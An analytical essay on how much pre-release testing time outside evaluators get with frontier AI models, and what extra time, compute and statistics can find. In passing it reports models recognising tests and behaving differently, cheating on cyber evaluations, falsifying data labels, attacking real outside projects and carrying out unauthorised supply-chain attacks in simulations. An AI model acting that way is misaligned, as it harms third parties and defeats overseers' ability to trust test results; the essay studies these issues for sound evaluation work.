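| o1-mini, September 2024 | 15 days | 12 days |
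| o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | — | Most work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | — | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 28 days | 22 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 15 days | 10 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | — | — |

METR had 15 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same as with o1-mini fourteen months earlier. Whether its access to OpenAI's models has shortened depends on the starting point, since the time nearly halved in the little over three months after GPT-5 but doubled over the nine months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is a poor starting point because OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access to it than usual, according to remarks by METR's Beth Barnes that Transformer reported.

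UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, from at most five for Sonnet 4.5 and probably six for Opus 4.5. UK AISI tested both Opus models for sabotage of safety research, so it already had much of its material when Opus 4.6 arrived. CAISI had one week with Opus 4.5 and one week for each of its two tests of Opus 4.6.

In September 2026, Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. These refusals are arguably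 more serious than short tests, but they should be counted separately, because averaging them in as tests of zero days would confuse how long testers get with which testers get the model at all.

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays, and had four business days with GPT-6 Astra in late summer. That is a third less time, but the comparison covers only two models.

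The steepest fall cited in the public debate, from months to days, uses GPT-4 as its starting point. The Financial Times's sources said GPT-4's testers had six months, but no outside group has published how long it had the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model, then tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week in May 2024. If testing time collapsed, most of the drop probably happened between those two models, before METR's dated series begins. The published testing windows since then have mostly been between a few days and four weeks.

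### What the record leaves out

METR's page on loss-of-control risks lists no evaluation report on an individual model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic alone launched at least five models in those seven months. METR tested at least one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that developers turned it away. During the same period, METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and published a *Frontier Risk Report* covering February and March. This work fits the aim in METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) of assessing the risk from the whole industry. An evaluator may therefore spend fewer days on each model partly because it thinks other work is more useful.

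The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Developers have a reason to publish the length of a test when they gave evaluators plenty of time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and evaluators have a reason to publish it when they think they had too little, as SecureBio did with Astra. Tests of ordinary length are the most likely to go unreported, so it is hard to know how long a typical test lasted in either year.

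The figures also combine tests of early and final model versions. UK AISI spent its three days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, whereas METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for 12 of its 15 days.

Most importantly, the record mixes new generations with updates. GPT-5 was a new generation, while METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement", so the drop in METR's time with the models from 28 days to 15 isn't good evidence that OpenAI became less careful. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra would be better, but there is no published figure for Astra.

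### Competition and the pace of releases

People who worked on the tests mostly blame competition, and data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, make this plausible. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score per model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for a year, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept the lead for about seven weeks.

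A delay therefore hurts a developer much more than it did in 2023. Four weeks (twenty business days) is about 8% of the year that GPT-4 spent at the top, but more than half of the seven weeks that the median leader spends there.

The release of o3 in April 2025 fits this explanation. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 31 March, ending a lead that OpenAI had held for more than three months. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 16 days later, on 16 April. Some of o3's testers told the Financial Times that they had less than a week to test it. The dates don't prove that Google's launch made OpenAI hurry.

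Developers also release models faster than evaluators can easily test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In between, it released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 with Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1. Counting each Mythos and Fable pair once and including limited releases, that is at least nine launches in 229 days, or about one every four weeks. An evaluator that wanted 20 business days with each would have been testing Anthropic's models almost continuously, with no time left for OpenAI's or Google's.

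Releases in the Opus line also became more frequent. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 about ten weeks after that, on 16 April according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Opus 4.8 followed six weeks later, and the next two gaps were eight or nine weeks.

The pace of releases can't explain everything. The median of seven weeks covers the whole period since February 2024, including the summer of 2025, when OpenAI gave METR 28 days with GPT-5. Evidently OpenAI could allow a month of outside access despite frequent releases when it chose to. A longer test also doesn't have to delay a launch by the same amount, because evaluators can begin on a late checkpoint while the company finishes its own work.

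Competition explains why a company wants a short test, but it doesn't justify one, because it doesn't make the model safer or its dangers quicker to find. A developer might answer that if it waits, a less careful rival will take the lead. This is a serious argument against one company waiting alone, but it would be much weaker if all the leading companies had to wait equally long.

### Computing costs

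Axios reports that soaring computing costs are putting pressure on testers, as is the pace of development. Agents are expensive to test because they can work on one problem for hours, and many do better the longer they run. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI caps its standard cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models, but has used up to 100 million in experiments. The institute found that recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so measuring their full capabilities may require paying for 40 times as much computing per attempt.

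The right token budget also differs between models. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. It saw only modest gains after the first 5 million, but had to run the larger test to learn this.

Higher costs can lead to shorter tests, because an evaluator with a fixed budget may run fewer tasks and finish sooner. But they are a reason to give evaluators more time or computing power. If a developer limits how fast an evaluator can use the model, a test with 40 times as many tokens could take up to 40 times as long. A developer that keeps the old limit and the old number of days has in effect shortened the test.

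### Security

Developers now have stronger reasons to be careful about who gets an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, and Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations after its own incidents. Testing a strong model with internet access and without its safeguards can harm people outside the test.

In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which ITPro describes as essentially a ban on foreign users. Three months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, says Anthropic gave the model to similar organisations in the US. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic hasn't confirmed why it withheld the model, and Ticong notes that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

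These cases concern which testers get the model and under what conditions. None shows a developer shortening a test for security reasons. Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, so starting tests earlier doesn't put another copy of it on someone else's computers, where it could be stolen. An earlier start does leave more time for leaks and for an intruder to misuse a tester's account.

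Security concerns can justify using fewer testers, having them work on the developer's premises, or starting later if the testing environment isn't ready. But if a company gives access a week late and keeps its launch date, the evaluator loses a week of testing even though the model needs just as much. The company could delay the launch by a week instead.

### Automation and reusable tests

OpenAI said its tests were shorter in 2025 because they had become more efficient, and outside evaluators have become more efficient too. METR built Hawk, an open-source platform for testing agents at scale, and reuses tasks from one model to the next. Besides its main work on GPT-5, METR evaluated Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok 4 and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and reported these evaluations in a single progress report (METR, 2025). It probably could not have evaluated so many models if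 each had needed new tasks.

Efficiency is probably not the main cause of the shorter periods, because several outside evaluators have reported running short of time. SecureBio cut the scope of its work on Astra, UK AISI didn't complete its agent tests of the same model, and Apollo Research declined to assess Opus 4.6 because new experiments would have taken too long. However, automation may well explain how OpenAI's own staff can run their standard tests in a week.

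Reusable tests also become less useful as models improve. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked how much more improvement its tasks could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best model so far on each task. This composite agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours with the faulty tasks removed. METR warned that both figures were too high because the method counts lucky runs in the agent's favor. Seven months later, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on a revised set of tasks, though it did not consider that estimate robust.

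Cybersecurity has the same problem. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", because a test can't distinguish between models that all score 95% on it, and the companies may have trained on it. Cisco had to write a new test for its own security models. When this happens, automating the old test saves evaluators little time, because people still have to write a new one.

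Automation justifies spending less time on the tests it speeds up, as long as those tests are still hard for the model. Testers could use the time saved to read transcripts and try things nobody planned, which machines do less well.

### The case for shorter tests of small updates

The best argument for a shorter period is that many new models are only slightly better than models already tested. Anthropic often uses this argument in its system cards. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and said the same of Sonnet 5 in June. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If the stronger model was safe enough to release, the weaker one probably can't do anything much worse, and testers don't have to start from scratch.

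METR used a more formal version of this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In August 2025 it had concluded that further "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to let AI systems automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. Incremental meant a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or in the tools and access it had. In November METR could therefore check only whether the new model stayed within those limits. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and in line with the trend, and OpenAI gave assurances about the other limits.

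METR then projected a range of plausible growth rates from its past measurements, took a figure near the top of that range, and assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models in internal use 60 days before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered anything below 20 hours too short to pose the dangers it was studying, partly because agents usually do worse on messy real work than on tests. A result like this can cover several small releases at once, and METR reached it with about half the access it had to GPT-5. In this case, a shorter test of an update seems to have been about as informative as a longer test of a new generation.

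METR admits most of the method's weaknesses. Its definition of "incremental" was circular, because an evaluator had to measure a model to find out whether the gain was small enough to justify measuring less. METR said it would in future define the limit by calendar time or computing power instead. In its projection, METR also assumed no sudden breakthrough, and it had not verified OpenAI's assurances. The test did not cover biological weapons, misuse or the model's alignment, so a developer could not use it to shorten tests for those.

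Small improvements also add up quickly. Since September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning. At that rate, if a model leads for seven weeks, the next leader scores about two points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by 2.0 points, and o3 beat Gemini by 2.4. A single step of this size can be too small to measure reliably, as the uncertainty range for Gemini's score alone was almost five points wide. But Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points, or four such steps, in eight months. The steps are smaller because releases are more frequent, and there is now more change to test over any given period than there was in GPT-4's day.

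Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an update. Opus 5 has a new whole number, yet was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sound like minor revisions, but Anthropic says they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that Opus 4.6 was also more than a minor upgrade, though it came only two months after Opus 4.5. UK AISI spent half as many working days testing Opus 4.6 as it had spent on Opus 4.5.

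Developers sometimes update a model without even changing its name. UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The checkpoint completed one of the institute's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. According to Shah, no model had completed Cooling Tower before. An evaluator who skipped this checkpoint as a small update would have missed that result.

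The argument is weakest for behaviour and safeguards, because a model can behave worse than an older one even if it is less capable. Sonnet 5 didn't advance Anthropic's frontier, but Anthropic judged that its alignment risk was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, and Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the instructions its chat service gives the model. Testers need to check behaviour and safeguards again for each release, however small the gain in ability.

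A shorter test is therefore reasonable when evaluators have recently tested a close predecessor in depth, measured the gain since then, and still repeat the tests of behaviour and safeguards. This would justify much of the drop in testing time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself called Astra a significant step up in cyber ability, yet it had less testing time than GPT-5.5.

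## What more testing time finds

SecureBio narrowed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra to fit a short test, so more days would have let it cover more. It's much harder to say what those days would have found, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one team tests the same model for a week, then for a month, and compares the results. The nearest evidence is on how scores rise with effort or computing power, and how many hours experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Little of this evidence is measured in calendar days, and the same work can take an afternoon or a month depending on how much of it testers can do in parallel.

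### The work that fills the days

Setting up tests depends more on engineers than on computing power. According to UK AISI's introduction to its engineering playbook, evaluators need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to the companies' models, and computers to host models themselves. Most of this can be ready before a model arrives, but it needs further work over time. UK AISI changed the security of its evaluations after agents in one of its tests attacked an outside project, and on 1 October 2026 it was still describing remaining work. Testers also have to set up each new model carefully because small changes in method can have a large effect on results, as UK AISI notes in its account of a joint exercise with other countries' institutes.

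Elicitation is done in rounds. Staff change the prompts or tools, run the model, read its failures and decide what to change next. More computers shorten the run, but not the time staff spend reading and deciding.

Tests for new abilities take specialists' time. UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. As a comparison for models' scores, it had people with doctorates or similar experience answer the questions, and they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. An institute can do this work in advance for abilities it expects. When a model can do something nobody planned for, or when old tests no longer work, the work starts after the model arrives, as it did for Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6.

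A single attempt at a long task has a minimum duration because the agent has to see the result of one step before it takes the next. Adding a second computer doesn't speed it up. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on week-long work. As models become able to do longer tasks, a single attempt at the hardest ones is therefore likely to take longer.

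A team that has time only to collect scores would miss problems that show up in the records of what a model did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 records of agents at work, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, one person would need 1,065 hours to read them, or almost 27 forty-hour weeks. Software can do much of the sorting, but people still need to check what it flags. The analysis found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a capable model look weak. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

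Repeating doubtful results mostly takes computing power, and better statistics can reduce how much is needed. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats a task only until the estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned attempts. It is designed to be more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most, so it probably removes fewer attempts when testing them.

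Finally, the developer fixes problems and tests the model again. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks to check its improvements. Computers can run these tests quickly, but retraining the model takes longer. If the fix changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, testers may also have to repeat earlier tests.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

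Some dangerous behaviours are rare, and testers can use probability to estimate how many runs they need to find one. Suppose each run independently has a chance *p* of showing the behaviour. The chance of not seeing it is 1 − *p* in one run and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* runs, so the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, testers need about 3/*p* runs. For a behaviour that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, the exact answer is 2,995 runs and the approximation gives 3,000.

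The table turns this into time, for an agent that takes eight hours per run.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Time with 50 runs in parallel | Time with 500 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 days | 20 days |

With 50 runs in parallel, 3,000 runs take 60 rounds of eight hours, or 20 calendar days with the computers running day and night. If a developer raises an evaluator's limit from 50 parallel runs to 500, the evaluator saves 18 days on the third row, which is more than most evaluators get in total. More computers can't reduce the time below eight hours, the length of one run.

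Rarer behaviours take more test runs to find, as Apollo Research's figures for falsified data labels show. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 36 in 100, so seven runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Astra's rate was 17 in 10,000, so testers need about 1,760 runs for the same chance, and a test of 100 runs would have only a 16% chance of catching it.

By the same formula, testers who see no instance of a behavior in *n* runs can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts for models that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, and found none. If the monitor catches every case, this puts the rate below about 1 in 900. The upper limit for any single model is higher, because the transcripts came from past tests of more than one model.

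A rate of 1 in 900 could still mean many cases after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Running more test queries for any plausible number of extra days would not close that gap.

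### When more runs add little

Runs are often not independent, because testers repeat the same tasks. Suppose a model always misbehaves in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of those it will face, and never misbehaves otherwise. If a tester writes 100 situations at random and runs each one 30 times, the 3,000 runs have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including the dangerous kind, because the repeats add nothing. To get the full benefit of 3,000 runs, the tester would need 3,000 different situations, which take much longer to write than to run. A faulty tool has a similar effect, because it can spoil every run in the same way.

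Jones and colleagues deal with this by giving each query its own probability. If query *i* produces the behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that *n* queries produce it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). When every *p*ᵢ is the same, this is the formula above. In practice a few queries account for most of the risk, so they try to predict the highest *p*ᵢ in a set of queries much larger than the one they tested.

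Even when the model refuses a query, the researchers measure how likely it was to give the harmful answer. They can calculate this from the model's output probabilities, without repeating the query thousands of times. They then convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, predicts that these scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers extend the line to forecast results for a larger set of queries.

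To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more serious error for safety, so 34% is still high. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, roughly the difference between a behaviour occurring once a year and once a month.

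The method could save testers weeks, but the test queries have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and the quick version needs access to output probabilities, which developers often don't give outsiders. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk of unseen queries. It used 309 requests, each in 25 wordings, and randomly assigned 30% of the data to testing and 70% to "deployment". If the individual wordings were split, nearly every request appeared in both sets, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can handle new phrasing than that it can handle new dangers.

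More testing helps less, or not at all, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real situations but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers then see the behaviour in 1 run in 10,000 and need 30,000 runs instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, they never see the behaviour, however many runs they do. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, although that doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In the 2,700 transcripts, UK AISI found a few cases in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

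OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, was less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results hold in other settings, but that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't cheating in pursuit of goals beyond the task they were given.

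More time can help indirectly by letting testers build more realistic tests. In its simulation of Astra, OpenAI used more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and it reports about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for Sol. If the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing, that many are enough to catch a behaviour that occurs once in 18,000 tasks. Real tasks should also look less like a test than invented ones, although OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness still limits what its alignment results show.

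### How scores change with effort

UK AISI's 2025 overview gives the best figure for what a known amount of extra time adds. Staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including its tools and instructions, and the model's score on the institute's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. The overview doesn't make clear whether staff measured the gain on the same tasks they had used for tuning. If they did, some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

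METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for only two weeks. An evaluator can do some of this tuning on older models, but a new model may need different tools or respond to different prompts. METR made a similar point about o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tested o3 over a "relatively short time", with only simple software around the model, and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. This was a prediction, since METR didn't run the longer test, but it fits UK AISI's result, and METR had no obvious reason to play down its own work.

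Several recent studies measure the effect of computing power, which testers can control more precisely than effort. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests with much higher token limits than usual. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times. In half the runs, the software showed them whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

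| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
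| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because of where the comparison starts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the raised limit is less than double the top of the usual range. UK AISI's summary of the same research starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the software tests by 10 million. The starting point doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

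The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The test set-up also helped the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 15.5 points when the software indicated whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often check an exploit by running it, so the higher figure is probably the better guide in cybersecurity. A plan for a biology experiment is harder to check, so the lower figure is probably the better guide there.

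Cyber tests show the clearest effect. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The institute also tests models on a network called The Last Ones, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

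A low token limit also makes progress look smaller than it is. UK AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the length of cyber task that the best current models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their abilities more than those of older models. Unequal limits can also make models harder to compare. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader who understood that o3 had a limit of 16 million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million asked how Claude would have done with more.

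These gains don't have to take many days or much money. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each task in a suite the size of McFadyen and colleagues', which has 71 cyber tasks, would cost about $3,550. An evaluator without a rate limit could run all the attempts at once and finish in little more time than the longest one takes.

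### Expert hours and human studies

Work that depends on people is harder to shorten. UK AISI's 2025 overview compares attacks on the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for both, meaning a way past the safeguards that works across many harmful requests. The first took 10 minutes of expert time and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

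Seven hours fits into one working day, so a three-day test would have been long enough for either system. If safeguards improve by the same factor again, one expert would need about 280 hours, or seven forty-hour weeks. A team could split the work, but perhaps not evenly, since one discovery often leads to the next. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so if testers find none in a short test of a well-defended system, they probably ran out of time.

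Studies of what a model helps people do take even longer. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks. A trial of that length would not normally fit into the longest access window with known dates, which is 28 days, even without counting recruitment and analysis. More computers would not shorten it, because cells need time to grow and novices need time to practise laboratory work by hand.

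The result matters because quicker tests can suggest something different. In UK AISI's own research, non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the AI group, or 2.7 times the probability.

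Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. UK AISI checked selected AI-written plans in a real laboratory, and its internal studies, according to Transformer, found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That finding seems to conflict with the trial, though the tasks and models may have differed. Only longer studies can settle such a disagreement, but the models in them are out of date by the time they finish. The models Hong and colleagues tested dated from the middle of the year before publication. Human trials are therefore more useful for judging how far to trust quick tests than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

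### Problems that came to light late

The GPT-4 tester claims, in the article that Goldbach reproduces, that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. That is about twice the longest dated access window since then. If the discovery really took that long, none of the outside evaluators with published dates could have made it before launch.

The claim comes from an anonymous tester, and the article doesn't name the capabilities or explain why they took two months to find. GPT-4's testers were working out what to look for in a new kind of model, with few ready-made tests, and they received new versions during testing. The capabilities may have been absent from the first version, or a tester with today's tools might have found them in a day. The claim is good evidence that open-ended exploration can produce findings late in testing, but it doesn't show that every model needs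 two months.

UK AISI was still following up on Astra's simulated attacks when OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, 25 days later, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. If OpenAI had released Astra four weeks later, customers and the public could have seen this finding first. The delay might not have changed OpenAI's decision, because the company knew about the earlier results and UK AISI may have shared the later ones privately.

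The extra weeks here let testers follow up something they had already noticed. This may be the most useful thing a longer testing period provides, since testers can't plan a follow-up before they have a first result. By contrast, UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 didn't need many runs to find unauthorised actions. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and at that rate about 35 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. But the test did need real internet access, without which even thousands of runs would not have revealed an attack on a real project.

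Cases like these can't show how often longer testing would have helped. People notice problems that turn up after a release, but a month of extra testing that finds nothing rarely gets reported. Some problems also surface only after release, because millions of users try things that no test team would think of.

### Diminishing returns

Testers who look for one particular behaviour gain less and less from extra runs. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs on average, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it in the first 1,000 runs. The second 1,000 add 23 percentage points and the third add 9. A team with a long list of concerns may do better to move on to the next concern after the first 1,000 runs.

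Test scores follow a similar pattern. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit in its cyber tasks added about the same amount to the success rate. In its example, a model might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. To gain another 25 points at that rate, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens. Eventually extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already failed, and the cost of each success starts to rise. Irregular suggests finding the token limit at which that cost is lowest. This is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost a typical criminal, but a government with a large budget might pay far more for one success.

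Some tests need very little time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another project reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. These shortcuts work because a small sample is enough to estimate an average score. They don't work for finding rare behaviour, since something that happens once in 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

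A score can also stop improving because of the test rather than the model. McFadyen and colleagues warn that better tools or a different way of spending the tokens might raise it further. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving noticeably at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. An evaluator who set a limit of 1 million tokens based on the older models would have stopped testing the newer ones too soon.

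Findings from work on safeguards don't build up steadily over time. An expert who needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak may have nothing to show after six, and a laboratory trial shows little until enough people have finished. Charnock and colleagues' case for longer windows rests mainly on work of this kind, such as designing new tests and adapting old ones. They support it with argument rather than measurements, and they assume that an evaluator keeps the same number of staff throughout, so that four times as many days means four times as many expert hours. An evaluator that has to divide its staff among several models would gain less.

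The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore good for repeated runs of a finished test and weak for open-ended work by experts. For repeated runs, a METR (2026) note on measuring ability gives a practical rule. If extra spending barely changes the score, testers can report the score alone, but if the score keeps rising, they need to report how it depends on spending. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget rises. Testers could then use the results, rather than a fixed number of days, to decide when a test is long enough. But they can do this only if the developer is willing to wait while the score is still rising.

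## Laws, codes and orders that name a number of days

The European Union's code of practice for AI models and AEF-1, a standard from a network of evaluators, both use a minimum of 20 business days. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a maximum of 30 days. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce than a rule that developers wait until test scores stop rising, because a developer and a tester could disagree about when that had happened.

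| Instrument | Period | Whom it addresses | If a tester gets less |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least 20 business days, as an example | Developers that signed it | The Commission can enforce the law behind the Code |
| AEF-1, December 2025 | At least 20 business days, as SecureBio cites it | Evaluators and developers that choose to use it | The evaluator can disclose it |
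| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Developers that choose to take part | Any shorter period is within the limit |

### The EU's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, known in the Act as models "with systemic risk". The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool. CSET considered the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer, while Meta refused.

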